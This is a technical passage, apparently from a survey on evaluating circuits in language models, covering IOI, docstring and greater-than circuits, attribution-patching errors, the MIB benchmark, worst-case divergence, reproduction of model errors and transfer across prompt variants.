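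On IOI prompts, the certified circuit in GPT-2 small reached 100% accuracy with 13% of the model's edges, whereas an ordinary EAP-IG circuit needed 30%. That 13% is still about 4,200 edges, far more than the 20 in each circuit that Méloux and colleagues compared.

The guarantee covers at most nine changes, and rewriting every prompt counts as 100. Deleting more prompts extends the guarantee. For the greater-than task, Anani and colleagues reached 50 changes by deleting each of 100 prompts with 99% probability. But this leaves only one prompt on average, and none about 37% of the time, so the result also depends on how the search treats an empty set.

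The ablation, the counterfactuals and the search settings stay fixed throughout, so the guarantee doesn't cover the problems Miller and colleagues found. The guarantee is also about which edges are in the circuit, not whether the circuit is faithful. If a search method makes the same mistake on almost every sample, the procedure will certify the mistake.

### Errors in gradient estimates

Gradient methods make such mistakes. Attribution patching assumes that the output changes linearly as an activation moves from its clean to its counterfactual value. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared its estimates with real patching in several model families. For the five components with the largest real effects, the average error, as a percentage of the range of real effects, was 18% on the IOI task in GPT-2 small and 69% on factual prompts in Pythia-410M.

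Errors in attribution patching can change which heads enter a circuit. Head 4.11, one of the two previous token heads in the IOI circuit, had the seventh-largest effect under activation patching, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. Most of the error was traced to how the rest of the network responds to the patch, so corrections based only on the patched component don't help much.

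Zhang and Wang estimate the curvature of the whole network's response and add it to the gradient estimate. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, one correction reduced the error from 18% to 12%, and splitting the patch into five smaller steps reduced it to 3%. But on the same task in Pythia-410M, one correction raised the error from 22% to 47%.

Using more prompts doesn't solve this problem. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that a few components account for most of the error and that each component's error is consistent across prompts of the same task. Averaging over many prompts therefore preserves the error, and searches on resampled prompts can produce the same wrong ranking. The paper recommends patching those few components exactly and using the results to correct the other estimates. Researchers can use gradients to choose candidates from thousands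 of edges, but they need to confirm the candidates and the finished circuit with exact patching.

### Fixing the measurement in advance

If every study chooses its own ablation, metric and circuit size, nobody can tell whether a new search method is better than an old one. MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, fixes these choices. Its circuit track has four tasks (IOI, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice questions) and four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, and every prompt has fixed counterfactuals. Researchers can search for circuits on public prompts, but the leaderboard tests those circuits on a private set. For IOI, the private set contains names and objects that don't occur in the public training and test sets.

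The benchmark tests finished circuits by real ablation, whatever method found them. It uses the normalised faithfulness formula, in which the empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1. To avoid depending on a single cut-off, it tests each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, and draws a curve of faithfulness f against the proportion of edges k. Two areas summarise the curve:

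CPR (circuit performance ratio) = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD (circuit–model distance) = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

A high CPR means the method finds parts that help the model do the task, while a low CMD means the circuits behave like the model, including where the model does badly. Suppose a method's circuits score 0.8 over half of the range and 1.2 over the other half. The CPR is then 1.0, because the errors cancel, but the CMD is 0.2.

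These summaries give most weight to large circuits. Sizes up to 1% of the edges account for about 1% of the area, while sizes from 50% to 100% account for half. A method that is much better at finding very small circuits, the kind people can hope to understand, would therefore gain little in these summaries. If a method's circuits scored 0 at every size up to 50% and then rose steadily to 1, its CMD would be 0.75. Circuits made of random edges got a CMD of exactly 0.75 on the IOI task in GPT-2 small.

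EAP-IG did best overall, with a CMD of 0.03 on that task. Patching each edge exactly scored slightly better there, at 0.02. But in the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, exact patching scored 0.49, while EAP-IG again scored 0.03. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have used too few prompts for the slower exact method. They also note that the effects of ablating single edges may not predict the effect of ablating many together.

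The replacement values again made a large difference. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, plain attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 when it used counterfactual activations to find the circuit and 0.28 when it used means. MIB tests every circuit with counterfactual activations, so a circuit found with means is tested with a different ablation from the one used to find it.

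## Checking the circuit prompt by prompt: worst cases and model errors

Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit can match the model on average even though its scores vary widely between prompts. Rare failures are also hard to detect from an average, because 1% of the prompts can hardly change it. Researchers have therefore looked for the prompts on which the circuit and the model differ most, and have separately checked the prompts that the model gets wrong.

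### The largest differences

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested the published circuits for the IOI, docstring and greater-than tasks using resample ablation. For each prompt, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's:

divergence = Σ p(t) × log(p(t) / q(t))

Here p(t) is the probability the model gives to token t, q(t) is the probability the circuit gives to it, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. If the model were certain of one name, a divergence of 0.59 would mean that the circuit gives that name a probability of 55%, 5.15 would mean 0.6%, and 14.64 would mean less than one in two million.

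They drew 1,000 clean and 1,000 counterfactual prompts per task and tested all one million pairs. The original datasets pair prompts more strictly. Paired IOI prompts mention the same place and object, paired greater-than prompts have the same noun and century, and paired docstring prompts differ only in argument names. They also ran the test with these original pairings.

| Task | Mean, free pairing | Maximum, free pairing | Mean, original pairing | Maximum, original pairing |
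|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

With free pairing, everything outside the circuit carries information from a sentence about something else. The largest IOI divergence came from the clean prompt "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", with activations outside the circuit taken from "Then, Samuel and Adam went to the garden. Daniel gave a drink to". The model's top answer was "Tiffany", but the circuit's was "them". That would be a natural ending for the counterfactual, in which Daniel may be giving the drink to both Samuel and Adam. The circuit failed to outweigh the rest of the model rather than confusing Tiffany with Sean, so a logit difference between the two names could easily miss the error.

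uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend free pairing by arguing that the proposed IOI algorithm doesn't depend on the place or the object, so changing them shouldn't matter. Free pairing is a reasonable test of whether the algorithm fully explains the model's output, but it is a harsh test of the circuit, because Wang and colleagues measured only how well their heads separate the two names. The IOI mean of 5.15 and the 87% faithfulness score therefore measure different things and shouldn't be compared directly.

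The original pairing lowers the average a lot, but it doesn't remove the bad cases. The ten worst IOI pairs listed for it use ordinary prompts from the original templates, and the circuit fails at the task itself on all of them, repeating the subject where the model gives the right name. In one of them, Jacob gives away a necklace after an outing with Stephen, and the circuit strongly predicts that he gives it to Jacob.

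Many of the worst IOI prompts involve a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some components outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active in romantic ones. The ten worst pairs under free pairing are weak evidence for this. They contain only six different clean prompts, the four pairs with a kiss all use the same sentence about Erica and Justin, and four others are about a basketball. Grouping all the pairs by object gives better evidence, and the circuit again did especially badly on "kiss" and "necklace". But it also did especially badly on some other combinations of object and place, and nobody has identified the components responsible.

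For the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs share one counterfactual, a function with an argument called "file". In all seven, the circuit's output was "file", a word that doesn't occur in the clean prompt.

The greater-than circuit held up best. Even in its ten worst pairs, its top answer matched the model's. The worst cases combine a late start year such as 1694, which leaves only five right answers, with a counterfactual year ending in 01, which allows almost any answer. The divergence is largest where the correct predictions for the two prompts differ most, so it doesn't point to a particular missing component.

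### How many prompts a worst case needs

Another sample might contain a worse prompt than any seen so far, so the observed maximum is not a guarantee. A percentile is easier to bound. Suppose a researcher wants a value that is at least as high as the true 95th percentile of the divergence. The sample's own 95th percentile could be too low by chance, so the researcher adds a margin of 0.01 and takes the sample's 96th percentile instead. This fails only if at least 96% of the sampled prompts happen to fall below the true 95th percentile. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate the confidence in such a bound as

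confidence = F(⌈(p + ε)n⌉ − 1; n, p)

where p is the percentile as a fraction, ε is the margin, n is the number of prompts, ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and F is the cumulative binomial distribution. For the 95th percentile, a margin of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the researcher needs 1,282 prompts.

With a margin of 0.04, 59 prompts are enough. The bound is the largest of the 59 values, and it fails only if all 59 fall below the 95th percentile, which happens with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. By the same reasoning, the largest value among 300 prompts is an upper bound for the 99th percentile with 95% confidence, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is 4.9%.

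A few hundred prompts are therefore enough for a cautious bound, but the bound may be far too high because it depends on a single extreme prompt. A set this small also can't rule out rarer failures. If a circuit fails on one prompt in a thousand, a sample of 300 will miss the failure 74% of the time. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence and a margin of 0.0005 takes 31,236 prompts.

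The formula assumes independent prompts, but each prompt in the main experiment occurs in a thousand of the million pairs. If the pairs count as only 1,000 samples, the confidence for the 95th percentile with a margin of 0.01 is 92%. The bound also applies only to prompts from the same generator, not to changed formats.

### What counts as a model error

Published accuracies for GPT-2 small on the IOI task range from about 80% to 99.3%, mainly because researchers count errors differently. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as right if the indirect object scored higher than the subject, which gives 99.3%. A stricter rule requires the indirect object to be the most probable of all tokens, so the model also fails if its first choice is a word like "the".

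*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) reports that GPT-2 small had an accuracy of about 91% on one test set, although it scored the right name above the wrong one in about 99% of the examples. Mueller and colleagues measured an accuracy of 92% when they let the model generate its answer.

A May 2026 audit of the model's IOI failures also used generated answers and found an accuracy of only 79.7% on 300 prompts. Most of the remaining gap came from one object, "the keys". The model failed on 93.3% of the 45 prompts in which someone gave away the keys. On prompts with the other seven objects, its accuracy was 92.5%, close to the other two results. With other random seeds, it still failed on at least 75% of the keys prompts. The version of the dataset that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used has eight objects, but keys are not among them,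 so their test could not have revealed this problem.

The audit was mainly meant to find internal features associated with failure. It used a sparse autoencoder that splits the residual stream at layer 8 into 24,576 features. The feature most strongly associated with failure was labeled "cryptographic keys" and was almost inactive on prompts without keys. An obvious explanation is that GPT-2 small misinterprets the keys as cryptographic keys and fails to track the names.

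But setting the feature to zero did not help, as accuracy on the keys prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%. With four other random seeds, different features ranked highest. The feature may only reflect the presence of the word "keys", and the failures may come from an earlier layer or from several features together. When a component is associated with the model's errors, an ablation is still needed to test whether it causes them.

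### Circuits that are right when the model is wrong

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, asked whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes. On the IOI task they compared only the two names, as in the 99.3% figure. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. A typical set of 300 prompts would therefore contain about three errors, far too few to show how a circuit handles them. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model on 99.1% of the prompts but reproduce none of its errors.

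They therefore calculated agreement separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. A circuit agrees with the model on an error only if it gives the same wrong answer. The table shows four IOI circuits under mean ablation, with faithfulness calculated using the normalised formula.

| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Agreement when model is right | Agreement when model is wrong |
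|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Search of Conmy and colleagues | 402 edges | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning (mean of three runs) | 256 to 268 edges | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Edge Pruning trains an adjustable gate on every edge and keeps the edges whose gates stay open. All three automatic searches looked for circuits that matched the model's full output distribution and did not reward correct answers, but their circuits were usually right where the model was wrong. Because there are only two names to choose from, a circuit that doesn't repeat an error must give the right answer, so the 26 heads correct about 85% of the model's mistakes. The EAP-IG circuit did best on the model's errors, but it keeps a fifth of all the edges in GPT-2 small.

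The gap depends on the ablation method. With resampling, the 26 heads reproduced 40.6% of the model's errors, but their agreement with its correct answers fell to 91.2%. Zhang and colleagues also tried optimal ablation, which replaces each missing component with a constant trained to bring the circuit's output as close as possible to the model's. The 26 heads then reproduced almost all of the correct answers but only 10.0% of the errors.

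The circuits may match the model less often on its errors because those errors are close calls. If the model's scores for the two names are nearly equal, any small difference between circuit and model can change the answer. To test this, the researchers paired each error with a correct prompt on which the gap between the model's two highest scores was the same to within 0.1 logits. They found pairs for 805 of the 884 IOI errors. On these paired prompts, the 26 heads still gave the model's answer for 94.9% of the correct prompts and 14.8% of the errors. For the EAP-IG circuit, the figures were 81.9% and 42.4%, so close calls account for part of that circuit's lower agreement on errors.

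Matching cannot rule out a circuit that simply favours the right name more than the model does, by a constant amount. Such a circuit would answer correctly on prompts the model narrowly gets wrong as well as those it narrowly gets right. Testing for this bias requires a separate control, which the researchers included in a later experiment.

Close calls explain more of the gap on ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. On the harder questions, a circuit with 2% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 80.0% of the model's correct answers, but only 46.7% among the matched correct answers. It reproduced 54.9% of the errors, so the gap disappeared after matching. On the easier questions, gaps of 15 to 21 percentage points remained for Gemma-2-2B circuits with 5 to 20% of the edges.

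The docstring task is an exception to the general pattern. The model chose the wrong one of 14 possible arguments on 35% of the prompts. Under mean ablation, an EAP-IG circuit with 500 edges reproduced 69.4% of these errors, which is far above chance with 14 options, so small circuits can reproduce specific mistakes. But this circuit reproduced only 65.6% of the model's correct answers. The manually found docstring circuit showed the usual gap, reproducing 77.1% of the correct answers and 35.8% of the errors. Resampling shrank that gap to 8 points, mainly by lowering the agreement on correct answers to 47.2%.

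### Attempts to recover the errors

Including more errors in the prompts used to find a circuit may not be enough to make the circuit reproduce them. When Zhang and colleagues searched for circuits in Gemma-2-2B on the harder ARC questions, the model answered 38.4% of the search prompts incorrectly. A circuit with 1% of the edges still matched the model on 80.3% of its correct answers but only 54.4% of its errors, so the rarity of errors can't fully explain this gap.

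For the IOI task, they repeated Conmy and colleagues' search but gave the few errors half of the total weight. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. On 100,000 prompts like those in the test set, this would mean agreement on about 245 more errors and about 7,600 fewer correct answers. Searching on 500 errors and 500 correct prompts gave similar results, with 44.2% agreement on errors and 91.4% on correct answers.

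The researchers also took the replacement activations from prompts that the model gets wrong. This recovered more errors, but adding a constant to the subject's logit worked at least as well. A circuit can therefore get a better error score just by choosing the subject more often, without containing the cause of the errors.

The most successful attempt kept the original 26 heads and added components from 3,574 further combinations of head and position. The researchers used gradients to propose additions and tested the proposals by exact ablation. They scored a circuit higher for reproducing the model's errors, and lower for being larger or for any drop of more than 0.5 percentage points in agreement on correct answers. They ended up with 63 additions.

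They tested this extended circuit on 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong.

| Circuit | Agreement when model is right | Agreement when model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original 26 heads | 99.34% | 14.2% |
| Original plus constant bias towards the subject | 98.93% | 20.4% |
| Original plus random additions of similar structure | not listed | 17.3 to 41.3% |
| Original plus the 63 chosen additions | 98.93% | 75.1% |

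Margin matching lacked a bias control. Here, the researchers chose the bias's strength on other prompts so that it would lose about as many correct answers as the extension, and it reproduced few errors. Random additions reproduced more, with a median of 29.3%, as one might expect when a circuit contains more of the model. Neither control comes close to the extension's 75.1%, so the chosen heads must contribute something beyond a bias or a larger circuit. The extended circuit also reproduced more of the errors under resampling, 60.9% compared with 40.9% for the original.

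The extension improves on the original circuit, but it has more than three times as many nodes, which makes it harder to understand. On a further 5,200 prompts, its agreement on correct answers was 0.85 points below the original's, more than the 0.5-point drop the researchers had meant to allow.

### How the added heads produce a wrong name

The extension reproduced 137 errors that the original circuit had missed. For example, GPT-2 small completes "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney". Zhang and colleagues traced many of these errors to the object being given. The added heads bring information about this object to the S-Inhibition heads, whose signal makes the name movers attend more to the subject. When they patched only this changed signal into the name movers' queries in the original circuit, the circuit gave the wrong name on 120 of the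 137 prompts.

They then kept the prompt the same but gave the added heads object information from a prompt about a snack. This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they held the S-Inhibition heads' outputs fixed during the same replacement, 68 of these corrections disappeared. Much of the object's influence therefore passes through the S-Inhibition heads, but the experiment can't show which property of the object matters.

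The object has no role in the proposed three-step algorithm, yet it affects where the circuit differs most from the model, how often the model's top answer is right, and which of the two names the model prefers in these errors. The algorithm seems to describe the usual case well but leave out a real influence on the model's choice.

The name movers' keys are a second cause of errors. Five heads in the first layer change how the model represents the indirect object, so the name movers retrieve it less and the negative name movers retrieve it more. Patching the keys at the indirect object's position reproduced the error on 35 of the 137 prompts, while patching them only at the subject's two mentions reproduced none. Wang and colleagues had expected these keys to contain little information about the task. Two of the five heads, 0.1 and 0.10, were already in their circuit, but only at the subject's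 second mention.

### Whether a circuit should explain mistakes

A circuit that finds the indirect object more reliably than GPT-2 small is no problem if researchers claim only that certain heads are enough to find it. But if they claim to explain what the model does on a given set of prompts, the model's wrong answers are part of that behaviour, and a circuit that corrects them is inaccurate on those prompts.

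Some errors may come from outside what one would naturally call the task's circuit. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied how seven language models choose the number of closing parentheses in a line of code. The four GPT-2 models never chose correctly when the line needed four. In CodeLlama-7b, a single head favoured the right number almost every time, while the full model was right 96% of the time. Rai and colleagues conclude that models fail when many unreliable components outweigh a few reliable ones. When they amplified the reliable components, accuracy rose from 0% to around 100% in some models. A circuit made of only the reliable components would do the task well but wouldn't explain the failures.

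This doesn't justify leaving errors out in general. In the IOI case, most of the recovered errors passed through the same S-Inhibition heads and name movers that produce the right answers, but with inputs that the original circuit had replaced with averages. An account of how the model succeeds can also predict some of its failures, as when Wang and colleagues misled the model by repeating the indirect object. But nothing in the proposed algorithm predicts the errors on ordinary prompts.

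The CMD score of Mueller and colleagues penalises any departure from the model's behaviour, good or bad, but it can miss errors because it uses average logit differences. For Gemma-2-2B on the harder ARC questions, Zhang and colleagues measured a CMD of only 0.05, where 0 is perfect. In the same setting, the circuit with 1% of the edges missed almost half of the model's errors.

Zhang and colleagues think a circuit meant to explain a model's behaviour must reproduce its errors, but that doing so isn't enough to validate the circuit. Requiring this is too strict for claims limited to prompts the model answers correctly, but it is clearly right if the circuit will be used to diagnose failures, because a circuit that gives the correct answer can't show why the model didn't. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong,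 with the number of prompts in each group. When a task has more than two possible answers, they also recommend counting how often the circuit makes a different mistake from the model's. Collecting even 100 model errors on IOI takes about 11,000 prompts.

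## Moving the circuit to new kinds of prompt

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit using one kind of prompt, in which only the subject's name occurs twice. If, by their explanation, the heads discard every repeated name, the circuit should still work when the rest of the wording changes but fail when both names are repeated. Researchers can check such predictions by running the unchanged circuit on the new prompts and comparing it with the full model.

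### Repeating both names

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the 26 heads on two variants of the original prompt. A DoubleIO prompt inserts "Mary was happy" into the usual sentence about John and Mary at the store, before John gives the drink. A TripleIO prompt also adds "Mary sat on a bench" after "Mary was happy". The right answer is still "Mary", but the proposed algorithm now discards both names. Wang and colleagues had tried similar prompts only on the full model.

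The table gives mean logit differences over 200 prompts of each kind.

| Prompts | Full model | Circuit | Circuit as share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | 90% |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 129% |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 259% |

The model's logit difference between "Mary" and "John" shrinks as "Mary" recurs, though at 2.118 it still makes "Mary" about eight times as probable as "John". The circuit's logit difference barely shrinks, and on TripleIO prompts it is slightly larger than on ordinary ones. The circuit therefore fails as an explanation of the model on both variants, because it doesn't reproduce the model's decline. Measuring only task performance would miss this failure, since the circuit still performs the task very well.

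### How the ablation gives away the answer

Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the way they tested it. The circuit includes its duplicate token and induction heads only at S2, the second "John". To test it, the experimenter replaces everything outside the circuit with averages, and that includes what the same heads do at the second "Mary". The result comes about as follows:

1. In the full model, these heads detect that "Mary" is repeated as well as that "John" is repeated.
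2. The ablation erases the signal about "Mary" and leaves the signal about "John".
3. The S-Inhibition heads therefore turn the name movers away from "John" only.
4. The name movers copy "Mary".

Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking. In effect, the experimenter has marked the wrong name in advance. The problem doesn't show up on ordinary IOI prompts, because "John" is the only repeated name in them.

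The heads' attention supports this account. In the full model, S-Inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the circuit, it attends more than twice as much to the second "John" as to the second "Mary". Duplicate token head 3.0 and induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 shift in the same direction. S-Inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model, which may be why the model still tends to prefer "Mary".

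If the missing signal explains the high scores, restoring it should lower them. For DoubleIO, the researchers added 10 edges that carry information from the second "Mary" through the duplicate token and previous token heads. The circuit's logit difference fell from 2.722 to 1.621, which is 77% of the model's. For TripleIO, adding 20 edges lowered it from 3.174 to 0.974, or 79% of the model's. With these edges, the circuits explain the model better, even though they perform the task less well. Restoring the connections from the first "Mary" alone made little difference.

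### What carried over to the new prompts

Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. They repeated the path-patching search on both variants and found the same name movers and S-Inhibition heads. Their new circuits contain all 26 heads and all 110 edges of the original.

The 100% figure depends on counting a head as one node regardless of token position. Wang and colleagues counted heads at particular token positions, so by their count a duplicate token head acting at the second "Mary" is a new node. The method also partly explains the edge overlaps (92% for DoubleIO and 85% for TripleIO), because the researchers built the new circuits by adding edges to the old one. The searches are still good evidence for the narrower claim that the model uses the same heads to do the same jobs on more names.

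The stated algorithm transfers less well to these prompts, because nothing in it would make the model prefer "Mary". A version that fits the results better is that each repetition produces a signal against the repeated name, and the name movers copy the name with the weaker signal against it. But this version doesn't explain why the signal against "John" is usually stronger.

Nainani and colleagues looked for the heads that determine which name the model chooses. The model and the new DoubleIO circuit both do better when "Mary" is the first name in the sentence. Previous token head 2.2 mostly attends to whichever name comes first, so they propose it as a decision point. The direction of the effect is puzzling, though. If head 2.2 passes on more information about "Mary" when that name comes first, the later heads should detect its repetition more easily and suppress it more, which would make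 the model worse on those prompts. The researchers leave a detailed study of this choice to future work.

In the greater-than circuit, a contrasting case, attention heads bring the start year to the end of the prompt, where MLP layers 8 to 11 raise the scores of later years. Hanna and colleagues tested the circuit by giving it the normal prompts and giving the rest of the model prompts with start years ending in 01. Later years then had 72.7 percentage points more probability than the other years, compared with 81.7 in the full model. When they swapped the two sets of prompts, the figure was −36.6.

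Hanna and colleagues also looked for related tasks that use the circuit. Their variants included the BC dates and reversed sentences described earlier. On the reversed sentences, GPT-2 small makes its mistake through the same circuit, which supports an explanation more strongly than a high score does because the same circuit is involved even when the model is wrong. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and real mathematical competence. Nainani and colleagues note, however, that the study's comparisons between variants are mostly qualitative.

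### One circuit for two mechanisms

The prompts used to find a circuit may themselves be of several kinds. Most automatic searches average each edge's score over all the prompts and return a single circuit, even if the model handles some prompts differently from others.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately made such a mixture. Their tasks included IOI and sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated list of names. They searched GPT-2 small with EAP-IG, kept the top 5% of edges and measured normalised faithfulness on each task.

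| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on IOI | Faithfulness on sequence completion |
|---|---|---|
| IOI only | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Sequence completion only | −0.47 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Each single-task circuit does badly on the other task, so the two tasks seem to need different edges. The circuit from the mixture does as well on each task as the circuit made for that task. Of its edges, 39% occur only in the IOI circuit, 32% only in the sequence circuit, 27% in both and 2% in neither. It is therefore mostly a combination of the two circuits, which its scores don't show.

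A search that patched every edge exactly gave a similar result, with scores of 0.84 on IOI and 0.46 on sequence completion. Mixing prompts from two tasks doesn't always produce a circuit that works on both. With plain attribution patching on Llama-3.1-8B, a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box gave a circuit that scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on the box questions.

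The same thing could happen within a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing one feature at a time, such as the order of the names or whether the people are called "Mary" and "John" or "Person X" and "Person Y". They found a separate circuit for each variant and tested it on the prompts of the others. To judge whether the circuit from variant i transfers to variant j, they compared it with the circuit found on j itself:

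shortfall = f(circuit from j, prompts from j) − f(circuit from i, prompts from j)

Here f is normalised faithfulness. A transfer fails if the shortfall is larger than the variation expected from the choice of test prompts, typically about 6 percentage points. Of 136 pairs of variants in three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither.

The two name orders in GPT-2 small are one of the 86 pairs. On ABBA prompts, where the indirect object comes first, the BABA circuit scored 0.55 and the ABBA circuit only 0.59. On BABA prompts, the ABBA circuit scored 0.52 and the BABA circuit 0.85. Rai and colleagues point out that one circuit may contain the other's essential parts as well as extra ones, so they treat failure as strong evidence of separate mechanisms only when it occurs in both directions. Four of the seven pairs that failed in both directions are IOI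 variants. In all three models, circuits for ordinary names and circuits for "Person X" failed on each other's prompts.

These counts are hard to interpret because the criterion penalises a circuit for scoring too low but not for scoring too high. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a circuit found on lists of eight boxes scored 1.98 on lists of two, almost twice the full model's effect, and still passed. The original IOI circuit, which scored 259% on TripleIO prompts, would also pass. In some of the 43 successes, then, the circuit may differ greatly from the model.

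The criterion also allows for chance variation in the test prompts but not in the circuit search. Circuits found on two separate halves of the same variant had a Jaccard index of only 0.58. The seven pairs that failed in both directions had lower indices, from 0.30 to 0.48, but a second search on the same variant might also produce some shortfall. For one of the seven, the shortfall in one direction was 5.9 points, compared with an allowance of 5.3.

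One of the IOI variants has the form of a DoubleIO prompt. The circuit that GPT-2 small uses on ordinary prompts scored 0.61 on this variant, with no sign of S2 hacking. The ablation explains the difference, because Rai and colleagues replaced only the second "John" to make their counterfactual, so the activations outside the circuit still contained the information that "Mary" is repeated. Their circuits also keep each chosen edge at every token position.

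### Many circuits for one mechanism

Makou and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their 75 copying circuits, which have different edges but work on one another's prompts. In the copying task, the model sees five words, then a target word, then ten other words, then the first five again, and should output the target. The researchers varied only how common the words are. They also repeated each search three times with fresh prompts to measure how much circuits differ because of the search alone.

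That measure accounts for most of the differences. In Pythia-1.4b, the largest model tested, the average Jaccard index was 0.37 between circuits for words of different frequency and 0.39 between circuits for words of the same frequency. The gap is reliable but very small.

The researchers started from the edges found in all five conditions and added the edges found in only one, to see what the remaining differences do. If those extra edges served words of a particular frequency, they should help mainly with those words. In Pythia-1.4b, they raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the words they came from and by 73 points on the others. The same number of random edges raised it by 1 point. Across the five models, the gain on other words was 81 to 97% of the gain on the original words.

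The researchers also copied the model's state at the last token from one prompt to another. In all but the smallest model, the output then followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, whether or not the words in the two prompts were equally common. The swaps worked best in late layers, where the state probably already contains the answer, so they mainly show that the model stores the answer in the same format for both prompts. They are weaker evidence that it computes the answer in the same way.

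A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results. Circuits transferred well between nouns of different frequency, and only one of the five models showed a significant advantage (1.9 percentage points) for the nouns used in the search.

### A control with two mechanisms

A test that never detects different mechanisms can't show that a mechanism is shared, so Makou and colleagues built models that use two mechanisms. Each prompt starts with one of two cues. With one cue, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of the last token and output the token that followed it, and with the other, it has to ignore the earlier text and answer from a table memorised in training. Two prompts that differ only in the cue can therefore have different answers.

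The researchers trained ten small four-layer transformers, and seven learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, they checked the rules by ablation. In six of the seven models, removing the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and removing the MLPs in those layers did the reverse. They then applied their usual search and transfer tests to these six.

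| Circuits compared | Jaccard index | Accuracy on own prompts | Accuracy on the other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4b, words of different frequency | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Small models, different rules | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.58 |

In the small models, the score compares only the two rules' answers, so guessing would give 0.50. Edges found for one rule did not help on the other. Repeated searches for the same rule found circuits with a Jaccard index of 0.79, and these worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts.

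The control makes it less likely that the tests missed two mechanisms in the Pythia models. But the researchers chose a task with two clearly different rules and kept only the models in which different components carry them out. They acknowledge that their method might not detect competing mechanisms that arise naturally in a pretrained model, which could share many components.

### Keeping edges or keeping components

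These comparisons also depend on whether the experimenter keeps only the circuit's edges or every edge from their source components. Suppose a circuit contains the edge from head A to head B but none of A's edges to 30 other components. In an edge-level test, only B receives A's clean output. In a source-level test, all 31 components receive it, because A is the source of at least one edge in the circuit.

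Makou and colleagues compared edge-level and source-level accuracy for the core of edges that their searches found in all five conditions. In Pythia-1.4b, the core's accuracy was 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level, a gap of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the gap was 22 points. These figures are for the shared core rather than complete circuits, but they show how far a source-level test can make an incomplete set of edges look complete. Such a test can also make different circuits look alike, because it cannot distinguish circuits whose edges start from the same components.

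The original IOI circuit and the corrected one contain the same 26 heads, so a list of heads would not distinguish them. The corrected circuit adds ten edges, which lower the logit difference on DoubleIO prompts by 1.1.

Makou and colleagues recommend edge-level scores as the main measure and describe source-level scores as an upper bound, which isn't true in general. The IOI circuit, for example, scored higher when Miller and colleagues kept only its specified edges. A source-level score can therefore be too high or too low, depending on what the additional edges do.

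### Tracing one prompt at a time

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoid averaging over prompts by tracing a separate circuit for each one. Their method needs a single run of the model and no counterfactual. It starts from the heads that affect the answer directly and works backwards:

1. Take one head and a pair of tokens, where the head attends from one to the other.
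2. Split the outputs of all earlier components into the directions to which the head's attention weights respond.
3. Remove the most influential pieces one by one until the attention between the two tokens falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are the signals that caused the attention.
4. Repeat the procedure for the heads that produced those signals.

They traced IOI prompts with both name orders and 15 wordings, using only prompts that the model completed correctly, and grouped the resulting circuits by how many signals they shared. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed one cluster for ABBA prompts and one for BABA prompts, with no clear subgroups for wording. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller clusters that followed the wording. Someone who tested only one model could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which format changes matter.

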